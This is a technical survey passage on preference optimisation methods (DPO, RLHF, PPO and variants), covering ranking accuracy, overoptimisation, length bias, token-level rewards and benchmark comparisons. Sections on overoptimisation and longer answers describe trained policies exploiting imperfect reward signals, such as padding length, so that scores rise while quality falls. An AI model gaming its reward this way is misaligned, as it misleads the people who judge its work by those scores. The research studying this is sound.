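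Even perfect training wouldn't give 100% ranking accuracy. If a fraction $p$ of labellers prefer $y_w$, the optimal policy for DPO or RLHF only adds $\frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1-p}$ to the reference policy's log-probability gap. In the example with −80 and −50, a 95% majority at $\beta = 0.1$ adds 29.4, which is slightly too little to reverse the deficit of 30. Angelica Chen and colleagues used this formula to calculate an idealised ranking accuracy for each model over a range of $\beta$. By total likelihood, the median was between 93% and 99%, so this limit explains little of the shortfall. These ceilings may be somewhat too high, because the calculation assumes that if all the sampled labels agree, nearly all labellers would agree.

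The DPO loss also shows how hard it is to correct a pair that the reference policy ranks wrongly. Let $c$ be the reference policy's log-probability for the rejected response minus that for the chosen one. The trained policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when the loss on it is at most $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss starts at 0.693 and has to fall to 0.554 if $c = 3$, to 0.049 if $c = 30$, and to 0.00005 if $c = 100$. The paper concludes that even mild errors in the reference can be almost impossible to correct. That is too strong for $c = 3$, but values of $c$ in the tens are ordinary for full-length responses.

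They then trained three models on Anthropic's dialogues and tracked individual pairs. For the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order when the validation loss was lowest. The loss fell mainly because the margin widened on pairs already in the right order.

These results don't mean that the policies write badly. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Once the weights had moved far from the starting point, the win rate fell, even though ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss on test pairs kept falling.

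### When the score improves and the text gets worse

Overoptimisation means that a policy's trained score keeps improving while its true quality declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in ordinary RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model instead of people to label the data for a second reward model, then optimised against the second model and tracked the gold score. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but in the original DPO paper Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a slight decline in one of their results was overoptimisation.

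In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss on log-ratios. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, at seven values of $\beta$ each. They describe a smaller $\beta$ as a larger KL budget. As their measure of true quality, they had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the dataset's.

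For all three losses, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence and then fell. With large budgets, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter models drifted furthest and began to decline almost immediately. IPO was the least affected and showed little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters. It also had lower KL divergences at the same $\beta$, as expected from its smaller targets.

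With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, a formula from the 2022 study fits the win rates well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data, and the curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall better than they support this particular formula.

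Training statistics gave no warning of the decline. Within any one model size, the accuracy of the implicit reward had no discernible relationship with the win rate, much as Tang and colleagues found for offline policies. The value of the loss was no better as a guide. Likelihood displacement isn't a reliable warning either. If developers have fine-tuned the reference policy on the chosen responses, these are roughly samples from it, so

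$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\Big[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\Big] \approx -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big),$$

which starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. The win rate rose at first as this average fell, and declined only after it had fallen further. A developer therefore has to judge the policy's own samples, at several checkpoints, to know when to stop.

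Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to poor coverage. In a toy problem with a single labelled pair, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

### Longer answers

Length is the best-documented feature that DPO exploits. Park, Rafailov and colleagues measured this effect with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). In Anthropic's dialogues, chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average, far longer than either kind of response in the data, and a smaller $\beta$ made them even longer.

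Their remedy subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. Repeating the DPO derivation with the reward $r(x, y) - \alpha |y|$ gives

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_l) + \alpha |y_w| - \alpha |y_l|\big).$$

If the chosen response is longer, its length already explains part of the preference, so the policy learns less from the pair. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and a chosen response 20 tokens longer than the rejected one, the pair's initial gradient weight is 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen response is 20 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73.

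The penalty brought answer lengths much closer to the supervised model's. Overall win rates changed little, even though the judge, GPT-4, is known to favour long answers. The benefit was clearest at equal lengths. Policies trained with the penalty and a small $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those from ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.5$, but had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. They also had larger KL divergences from the reference, so added length is not simply a sign of drift. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a later method that shortens answers by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

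Controlling length doesn't stop overoptimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to their 2.8-billion-parameter runs, the win rate still rose and then fell, and with larger KL budgets it was lower than without the penalty. They also found that length alone predicted the implicit reward of the policy's own samples best for the smallest model and for small KL budgets. This suggests that a policy with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference model, relies on the simplest feature that distinguishes preferred from rejected responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues more broadly that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation pressure, and applies this argument to DPO by treating the implicit reward as the imperfect score being optimised.

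### Credit for single tokens

A preference label covers a whole response, but the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and each term can serve as a score for one token. *From r to Q* (2024) gives these terms a meaning from reinforcement learning. Let $s$ be the prompt plus the text so far, and define its value as

$$V(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)}\big[e^{r(x, y)/\beta}\big],$$

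where the average runs over the reference policy's ways of finishing the text. At the start this equals $\beta \log Z(x)$, and for a finished response it equals the reward. If a token $z$ turns $s$ into $s'$, the closed form of the optimal policy implies that

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(z \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)} = V(s') - V(s).$$

A token's score is therefore its advantage, the amount by which it improves the prospects of the text.

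The earlier example had reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, rewards 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta = 1$. Suppose the second and third responses share a first token and differ in the next. The value rises from 1.027 at the start to 1.523 after the shared token, so the shared token scores 0.496, although no label rated it individually. The second token scores −0.523 in the second response and 0.477 in the third. Adding the two token scores gives −0.027 for the second response and 0.973 for the third, which match the log-ratios found earlier.

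*From r to Q* proves, working backwards from the last token, that token-level rewards and optimal value functions for single tokens (Q-functions) correspond one to one when each token leads to exactly one next text. But a policy determines only advantages, which don't identify where in the response the reward arose. Suppose two responses share a token and then end differently. A reward of 0.8 for the shared token and 0.2 or 1.2 for the ending gives the same totals, preference labels and optimal policy as a reward of 0 for the shared token and 1 or 2 for the ending.

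The proof also concerns exact optima, so only experiments can show whether a real network's token scores pick out the words that made an answer better. The paraphrase experiments give reason to doubt that they do, because the scores followed particular wordings instead of meaning.

Developers use the token scores anyway, because labels for single steps are expensive. According to *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), several methods use them as per-token rewards in reinforcement learning. Another method, Implicit PRM (process reward model), trains the implicit reward to classify whole solutions as correct or incorrect, without preference pairs. It then uses the tokens' log-ratios to score the intermediate steps.

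## Why can reinforcement learning win without new preference data?

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the online policy usually beat the offline one, even though the preference model that labelled the online samples had learned from the same pairs as the offline policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than its training pairs do, and it may lose some. The policy's own samples add no human judgement, because the reward model labels them. DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs, so it ought to do at least as well as reinforcement learning.

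### When both routes must end at the same policy

Swamy and colleagues first prove that the two routes can't differ in an idealised setting. Every policy gives each response a score, namely its log-probability. Suppose that the reward model can express exactly these scores and no others, that $\beta = 1$, and that the reference policy is uniform, so the KL penalty does nothing but reward randomness. Offline training picks the policy $\hat\pi$ that minimises

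$$-\sum \log \sigma\big(\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

Reward modelling minimises the same loss with $r(x, y)$ in place of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$. The loss is the same and so is the set of available functions, so the solution is the same too, and $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$. The reinforcement learning stage then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x, y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi),$$

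which is highest at $\pi = \hat\pi$. Reinforcement learning has returned the policy that offline training had already found.

Swamy and colleagues extend the proof to DPO with an ordinary reference policy, if they also assume that the policy class contains the best of all policies. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that RLHF and DPO end at the same policy if the rewards the reward model can express are exactly the implicit rewards the policy class can produce, up to a constant for each prompt. This holds even when the reward model can't express the true reward and the policy class doesn't contain the best policy.

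The proofs by Swamy and colleagues assume each loss has a single minimiser. Without that assumption, they show only that the two routes have the same set of solutions. A large network can usually fit a finite set of preference pairs in many ways, and which fit training finds may depend on whether the network outputs one score or a probability for every token. So a gap between the two routes in practice wouldn't contradict the theorem.

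### Testing the rival explanations

Swamy and colleagues looked for such a gap in summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The policy and the reward model started from the same supervised checkpoint and were trained on the same pairs, and the reward model had just one extra linear layer. Both routes used the DPO loss, so a difference between PPO and DPO couldn't explain the result. On the online route, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. The policy generated all the summaries before training on any of them, so this was one round of iterated DPO and not a full reinforcement learning loop.

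With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with DPO, and by more than a second pass over the human pairs. To check that the online policies weren't just scoring well with GPT-4o, the researchers also measured a combination of data likelihood and KL divergence from the reference policy. The extra online round improved this measure too.

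Tang and colleagues concluded that fresh samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues reply that the reward model's labels on those samples are redundant, since anyone with the reward model could in principle compute the optimal policy without sampling. This reply is weaker than it looks, because redundant information can still be hard to compute. The prime factors of a large number, for example, add no information to the number, but finding them takes work. Sampling may be how gradient descent does the computation needed to find a good policy.

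Poor regularisation is at most a contributing cause. The coverage theorems suggest that DPO does worse because it fails to stay close to the reference policy. But adding a KL penalty computed on fresh samples doesn't fully close the gap, SimPO does well with no reference policy, and both routes in this experiment had the same form of regularisation.

Extra samples might also make a good policy easier to find even though they are redundant, just as extra clues make a sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution. To test this, Swamy and colleagues added new prompts that nearly tripled the online training set, but the win rate hardly changed.

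To test whether reward models are better than policies at learning from a mixture of sources, Swamy and colleagues built a narrow dataset in which the supervised model wrote every response and GPT-4o labelled them. Online training that started from the DPO policy still improved it, but online training that started from the supervised model only matched offline DPO. They find the second result unsurprising, since the reward model was just relabelling the same kind of samples. But it suggests that part of the original 10 to 12 points was due to the source of the offline responses, and that following the advice to generate pairs with the starting model would have recovered that part.

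The last rival explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses than implicit rewards do. Swamy and colleagues agree that they do, but found a gap on familiar data too. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the ordinary reward model was the most accurate, followed by a policy's log-probability and then DPO's implicit reward. The order was the same when each model picked the best of many new summaries. Better generalisation therefore can't be the root cause, because something already made the reward model easier to learn on familiar data. This finding isn't secure, since Lin and colleagues found the two kinds of reward about equally accurate on familiar data.

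### Simple judges and the policies they allow

Swamy and colleagues' own explanation begins with the *generation-verification gap*, which means that judging an answer can be simpler than producing one. For example, you can judge a route through a maze by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one you need to know which way to turn at every junction. Summarisation seems to have this gap too, since a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.

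The explanation also requires that a network can learn a simple judge from fewer pairs than a complicated policy. For this, Swamy and colleagues rely on other research suggesting that gradient descent tends to find simple functions, even in networks that could represent very complicated ones. They need this research because the theorem uses equally large classes of reward models and policies, so class size can't explain the difference. There are several competing theories of why gradient descent behaves this way, but the argument doesn't depend on which is right.

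RLHF fits a simple reward model first, so reinforcement learning only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. DPO searches all policies, including many that are not optimal for any simple reward model. If the reinforcement learning step is exact, and a simple reward model can express the implicit reward of the best policy in the smaller set, RLHF finds the policy in that set that makes the preference labels most probable. There is no known way to impose the same restriction on DPO directly. The only known method is to fit a simple reward model and then optimise against it.

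Learning a reward can be easier than learning a policy, even though every reward corresponds to a policy and vice versa. The difference is in how hard it is to convert one to the other. *From r to Q* showed that a policy's token probabilities encode how good the prospects are after each possible next token, and converting between these probabilities and prospects takes only a logarithm or an exponential. Working out the prospects of unfinished responses from a reward for finished ones is harder, because it is the reinforcement learning problem itself. DPO has to learn those prospects directly from the labels.

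If this account is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging a response is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks. In one, the policy wrote two-word summaries, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53. Summaries this short need little planning, so the policy is hardly more complicated than the reward. GPT-4o generated and ranked the training pairs. Online training raised the DPO policy's win rate by at most about 1 point.

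The other task made the judge more complicated by setting the reward to ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary reappears in the same order. A perfect judge would have to know the reference summary for every post, and anyone who knew it could write that summary themselves. Online training did not improve the score here either, even though there was still room to improve, since a second epoch of offline DPO raised it slightly.

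These two results are the best evidence for the account, because it predicted both and the rival explanations mostly didn't. But each result has another possible cause. When summaries are only two words long, the offline pairs cover much more of what the policy might write, so coverage should also matter less. And a reward model that has failed to learn ROUGE-L can't give the policy a useful training signal, whether or not judging is easier than writing.

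The account also predicts that the gap will close when there are enough pairs to determine the policy completely. In the ordinary summarisation task, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points across different fractions of the dataset. Swamy and colleagues conclude that even the full dataset, about 93,000 pairs, is far too small. They may be right, but the prediction is then still untested.

### Which model is too limited?

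Shi and colleagues study what happens when one of the models can't represent the function it is meant to learn. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and measure success by the RLHF objective with the true reward. In the table, "online DPO" means DPO trained on pairs generated by the current policy and labelled according to the true preferences.

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the optimum? | Result |
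|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good as DPO, and online DPO may not catch up |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| No | No, and the classes match | RLHF and DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, and the classes differ | Either can win |

One example illustrates most of the table. It uses the one-parameter policy from the discussion of DPO as a weighted projection, with probabilities proportional to $(e^\theta, e^{-\theta}, 1)$ and a uniform reference at $\theta = 0$. Here the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, so the starting policy has a mean reward of 0.67. Relative to the third response, raising $\theta$ makes the first more likely and the second less likely, and lowering it does the reverse. In the labels, the first two responses beat the third equally often, so DPO's best fit is $\theta = 0$ for every $\beta$,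 and the policy stays at the reference.

RLHF with the true reward optimizes that reward directly instead of fitting the comparisons. Moving $\theta$ in either direction makes the third response less likely, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimum is $\theta = 10$ or $-10$. One of the good responses then gets almost all the probability, and the mean reward is nearly 1. With fresh pairs, DPO would also get close to this optimum. If chance moves $\theta$ slightly above zero, the policy writes the first response more often than the second, so labellers compare the first with the third more often, and $\theta$ rises to about 10. But fresh pairs don't always help. With rewards of 12, 12 and 0, $\beta = 1$, and $\theta$ limited to between −2 and 2, Shi and colleagues found that online DPO ends at zero, as offline DPO does, while the RLHF optimum is at either end of that range. In that case, the evenly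 split labels between the two good responses pull $\theta$ back toward zero more strongly.

If the restriction applies to the reward model instead of the policy, the reward model can only give scores of the form $(\varphi, -\varphi, 0)$. Its best fit is zero for all three responses, so RLHF returns the uniform policy. DPO with an unrestricted policy fits the labels exactly and splits almost all the probability evenly between the good responses. If both models have the restriction, both methods return the uniform policy.

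Online DPO wins in another variant, with rewards of 24, 12 and 0, $\beta = 1$, and $\theta$ limited to the range from −2 to 2. When all pairs are equally common, offline DPO and RLHF with a matching reward model both stop at $\theta = 0.76$, with a mean reward of 15.8. They stop there because the second response keeps beating the third, which holds $\theta$ down. In online training, the policy writes the second response less and less often, so that comparison becomes rare and $\theta$ rises to 2, where the mean reward is 21.0. But this version of online DPO receives new labels from the true preferences, so its win doesn't help solve the puzzle that Swamy and colleagues posed.

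Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, using a public reward model for harmlessness as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. As predicted, RLHF did better with the limited policy and DPO did better with the limited reward model. The second result was almost guaranteed, because DPO was online and got its labels from the true reward, while RLHF used the limited reward model. For stability, they also used regression on reward gaps for the reinforcement learning step, so these runs are weak evidence about PPO.

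They also cite larger experiments by other groups, one of which fits their explanation poorly. They attribute DPO's win over PPO on film reviews in the original 2023 DPO paper to a weak reward model, but in that experiment DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the true scores.

It isn't obvious which row of the table applies to a real language model. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely to fall short than a reward model of the same size, because the policy has the harder function to learn. But InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model had 6 billion, which might seem to favour DPO.

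### Why a reward with few features needs fewer pairs

The harder function also takes more data to learn. Suppose 1,000 features of a response could matter to labellers but only five do, and each of the five raises or lowers the reward by the same amount. There are about 8.3 trillion ways to choose five features and 32 ways to choose their signs. Identifying the right combination takes at least 48 yes-or-no answers. If all 1,000 features mattered, there would be $2^{1000}$ combinations, and identifying the right one would take at least 1,000 answers.

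A preference label is a noisy yes-or-no answer. When the better response wins 73% of the time, one label carries about 0.16 bits of information. The five-feature reward therefore requires at least about 300 pairs, and the other reward requires at least about 6,250.

A policy can't always use this simplicity. Suppose a response has two tokens and $\beta = 1$. The first token is A or B and earns no reward. The second earns 2 if it is good and 0 otherwise. The reference policy writes a good token half the time after A, but only a tenth of the time after B. The prospects are $\log(0.5 + 0.5e^2) = 1.43$ after A and $\log(0.9 + 0.1e^2) = 0.49$ after B, so the optimal policy has to raise A's log-ratio above B's by 0.94, even though A and B earn the same reward. For each possible first token, the policy has to learn how well the reference policy is likely to continue, and that may depend on all 1,000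 features.

Shi and colleagues turn this into a theorem about a two-token task. The reward for the first token depends on $k$ of $d$ features, and there are $n$ labelled pairs. They measure the average squared error in the reward differences between paired responses. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the error is

$$\text{reward model: at most } \sqrt{\frac{k \log d}{n}}, \qquad \text{DPO: at least } \frac{d}{n}.$$

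With $k = 5$, $d = 1000$ and 5,000 pairs, the reward model's bound is 0.08 and the other is 0.2. The reward model's bound stays lower only up to about 29,000 pairs. Beyond that, the theorem no longer proves an advantage, but the reward model need not do worse, because ordinary fitting also gives it an error of about $d/n$. The proven advantage in the quality of the final policy ends sooner, at about 3,000 pairs in this example if we also ignore factors that depend on the data.

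Two of the theorem's assumptions favor the reward model. First, the reward model reaches its bound using a penalty that pushes most feature weights to zero, and ordinary reward-model training doesn't include this penalty. Second, in the constructed task, the features of the finished response already contain the complicated part of the reward, and its correct weight is supplied, so the reward model has to learn only the simple part. The proof treats the complicated part as unknown to DPO.

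An experiment with GPT-2-large gives some support outside the construction. Shi and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 to 9,000 safety pairs, either as a reward model or with DPO. As the number of pairs fell, the reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward, whether the labels marked the safer answer or the better answer overall.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had already compared the two methods by counting weights. In their setting, the reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features, and the policy's unnormalised log-probability is a weighted sum of $d_P$ features. They measure how far the trained policy's mean reward falls short of the best possible, without subtracting a KL penalty. Both methods lose something proportional to $\beta$ for staying near the reference policy. The loss from having limited data is, up to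 constants and logarithms,

$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

With $\beta = \sqrt{d_P/n}$, DPO's loss becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. If the policy needs 25 times as many weights as the reward, DPO needs 25 times as many pairs to match RLHF. At a fixed $\beta$, DPO's loss can be smaller than RLHF's. For example, if the policy and the reward each need 100 weights and $\beta = 0.1$, the two losses are equal at 10,000 pairs, and DPO's is smaller beyond that.

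If the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the features, RLHF has an extra error that more data can't remove. Tuning $\beta$ doesn't always let DPO avoid a permanent error, although Nika and colleagues conclude that it can. In the example with rewards 1, 1 and 0, the one-parameter DPO policy stays uniform for every $\beta$, so its mean reward stays a third of a point below the best.

### Does the advantage carry over to large models?

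None of these counts applies directly to a large language model, because its policy and reward model have nearly the same number of weights and both learn their own features. Shi and colleagues point out that DPO needs no extra data when the score of a whole response is a weighted sum of features and the policy uses the same features for whole responses, because the reward model and the policy then have the same weights to learn. Their result depends on the policy having to work token by token. Real policies do work that way, but nobody has measured how much more complicated the resulting function is. The experiments used small, old models, and Swamy and colleagues tested only summarisation.

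Overoptimisation is a more serious worry, because a simple reward model may also be easy to exploit. A reward model that has learned little more than "longer is better" is very simple and can be trained on few pairs. Restricting the search to policies that are optimal for simple reward models would then favour the policies that write the longest answers. The theory of Swamy and colleagues explains why RLHF may need less data to find the policy that best fits the labels, but it gives no guarantee about responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

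Their experiments don't settle this either, because the policy was trained for only one round, on samples it had generated at a low temperature, and so had little opportunity to exploit the reward model. In Tang and colleagues' longer online runs, the win rate eventually fell as the policy moved further from the supervised model, although the online policy was usually still ahead at a given distance. The reward model's advantage therefore seems to last for a while, and developers who want to train longer will probably need new preference labels.

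## Which methods do better in experiments, and which are in use?

Theory predicts when one method should beat another, but rarely by how much. Measuring the difference on a real model requires giving each method the same starting model and labelled data, or the result may reflect those instead of the loss. Each method also needs a similar amount of tuning, but inventors tend to tune mainly their own. The comparison should account for compute, because a developer could put the savings from a method that needs less of it into more data or more runs. The evaluation has to be the same too, since the SimPO and CPO papers reported very different AlpacaEval 2 scores for the same starting model.

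### PPO and DPO on dialogue and code

Xu and colleagues ran one of the first broad comparisons in 2024. They used five methods to train Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogues. They scored the results with a public reward model not used in training, and used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with the dataset's chosen responses.

| Method | Reward | Wins against chosen (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
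| Supervised model | 0.532 | – | – |
| RRHF | 0.523 | 28 | 39 |
| PRO | 0.529 | 37 | 37 |
| DPO | 0.611 | 55 | 24 |
| Iterated DPO | 0.678 | 55 | 27 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 57 | 22 |

The two ranking losses didn't improve on the supervised model's reward. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO beat DPO 42% to 30% and iterated DPO 36% to 28%, and the rest were ties.

A second dataset, SafeRLHF, tests whether a model gives safe answers to risky questions. Starting from a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions, PPO gave safe answers 99.5% of the time and DPO only 55.4%. Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's lower score to noisy pairs and to a mismatch between the starting model and the data. Fine-tuning first on the dataset's safe responses, to reduce the mismatch, raised DPO to 71.8%. Dropping the pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and dropping the pairs in which both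 were safe raised it to 95.8% but made the answers much less helpful. Four rounds of iterated DPO reached 99.9%, slightly above PPO, but the answers were still much less helpful than PPO's.

The widest gaps were in programming, where test cases show whether a program works. On the APPS problems, PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. For iterated DPO, the model wrote five programs per problem, and those that passed the tests counted as correct. With the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama, the supervised model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts, iterated DPO 34.2% and PPO 44.4%. On competition problems, the figures were 3.9%, 3.7% and 9.1%. But PPO's advantage depended on model size. At 7 billion parameters, it solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, just below the supervised model's 30.0%, so the paper's claim that PPO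 beats the other methods in all cases is too strong.

On CodeContests, a harder set, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten. The supervised model solved 15.2% of the test problems, PPO 22.4%, iterated DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. After one epoch, the ordinary DPO model was writing meaningless fragments of code. But it had trained on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, while the PPO model had trained on test results for its own programs. The result shows that offline DPO can ruin a coding model, but not how much of the damage came from the loss rather than the data. Squeezing is a plausible cause, because a model often assigns low probability to programs it didn't write before training on them.

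Iterated DPO's failure needs another explanation, because online DPO matched GRPO on mathematics with checkable answers in the later experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues. The reason may be how hard the problems were. Lanchantin and colleagues started with a model that already solved about half of its test problems, so it could usually supply both a correct and an incorrect solution. Xu and colleagues used hard programming problems, on which all five of the model's attempts often failed. They then used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response, which made many of the pairs partly offline again.

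The same study shows that a poor PPO set-up can easily reverse a ranking of methods. The table shows results for a basic version of PPO as three changes are added one at a time. The last column gives the share of CodeContests problems for which at least one of 1,000 programs was correct.

| Version | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory (%) | CodeContests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6 | 12.0 |
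| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 | 15.4 |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3 | 19.6 |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4 | 21.4 |

Normalising the advantages means rescaling them within each batch to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The moving reference is a running average of the policy's weights, so it slowly follows the policy. None of these changes made much difference on dialogue. On APPS, basic PPO scored 18.0% and iterated DPO scored 34.2%, so a comparison that stopped at basic PPO would have made DPO look far better. The moving reference also changes the objective, because the KL penalty no longer ties the policy to its starting point, as with REBEL's updated reference. Part of PPO's lead therefore comes from a weaker constraint.

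### Four choices and their sizes

Competitive programming is an extreme case. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured a wider range of skills in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, using Tülu 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2. They changed one part of the training at a time and averaged the results over six categories, from factual knowledge to safety.

| Change | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
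| Add DPO on the best of 14 preference datasets | 56.8 | 61.0 |
| Replace DPO with PPO | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Use a 70B reward model instead of 13B | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| Mix in maths and coding prompts | 62.8 | 62.4 |

The data mattered most. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, which has a separate rating for each aspect of a response. The worst, 2024 Chatbot Arena votes, lowered the average to 51.5, mostly because the safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. Dataset size predicted quality poorly. HelpSteer, with about 9,000 pairs, gave nearly the same average as Anthropic's dialogues, with 158,000.

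The comparison of algorithms used the same labelled pairs to train PPO's reward model and DPO. PPO scored higher on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. It was 2.9 points ahead of DPO in coding and 1.3 ahead in reasoning, but 2.5 behind in truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came entirely from the 2023 Chatbot Arena data, on which DPO greatly reduced safety and PPO reduced it less. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other, so PPO's overall lead partly reflected how well it coped with bad data.

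Better reward models helped PPO less than their test scores suggested. When each reward model picked the best of 16 answers, the larger one improved on the supervised model by 10.3 points and the smaller one by 5.8. After PPO, the policies differed by only 0.6 points overall. Most of that difference came from GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. Training on GSM8K prompts with a large reward model raised it to 62%. A developer with one target task can therefore use PPO to learn from unlabelled prompts, which offline DPO can't do.

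The final runs used Llama 3 8B. In Ivison and colleagues' table, DPO scored 64.1 and PPO with a reward model of the same size scored 64.9, although they write that DPO did better. A 70-billion-parameter reward model raised PPO to 65.8, but mixing in the extra maths and coding prompts then cut it to 58.9, a drop much larger than the difference between the two algorithms.

### Offline losses after equal tuning

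The most careful comparison of offline losses does not include reinforcement learning. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained models with eight losses, using the same preference pairs and starting from the same supervised models. For most losses, they tried at least six values of the scaling constant, each with several learning rates. The experiments used 651 GPU-days.

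ORPO and a similar loss, ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning), normally train a base model in a single stage, with a supervised term built in. Gorbatovski and colleagues first changed both methods, moving the supervised training into a separate stage and keeping only the preference term for the second. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised ORPO's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. ASFT rose only from 14.5% to 16.4%. Keeping the supervised term in the second stage made both methods worse than their original single-stage versions. Doing without a separate supervised stage, ORPO's main selling point, therefore gave a much lower win rate here.

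The other change was a constant that multiplies the log-odds in both losses. This constant is β in the paper, but it is not the weight of a KL penalty. Tuning it added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT on AlpacaEval. On Reddit summaries, tuning it added 43 points to ASFT's win rate, so a comparison without the constant would have made ASFT look ineffective when it is nearly competitive.

DPO's best $\beta$ also varied: it was 0.05 for summaries, 0.01 for a 3-billion-parameter chat model and 0.003 for the 8-billion-parameter one. All three are below the usual default of 0.1, so comparisons that use the default may well underrate DPO.

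After tuning, losses did about equally well whether they scored responses by log-ratios or log-odds. The larger difference was between pairwise and pointwise losses. *Pairwise* losses, such as DPO, depend only on the gap between the scores of the two responses in a pair. *Pointwise* losses push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down, each towards its own target. The table gives the Arena-Hard win rates for Llama 3.1 8B, with an uncertainty of about 2 points either way.

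| Pairwise loss | Win rate (%) | Pointwise loss | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | APO-Zero | 17.3 |
| ORPO | 20.9 | Cal-DPO | 15.2 |
| IPO | 19.1 | NCA | 15.1 |
| DPO | 19.0 | ASFT | 13.5 |

The split between pairwise and pointwise losses is probably reliable, though the gap between any two neighbouring methods is not. If the type of loss made no difference, the four pairwise losses would take the top four places only 1 time in 70. Every pairwise loss also beat every pointwise one with Mistral 7B. The pattern was weak or absent in the smaller experiments. On summaries, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, and the best method was pointwise.

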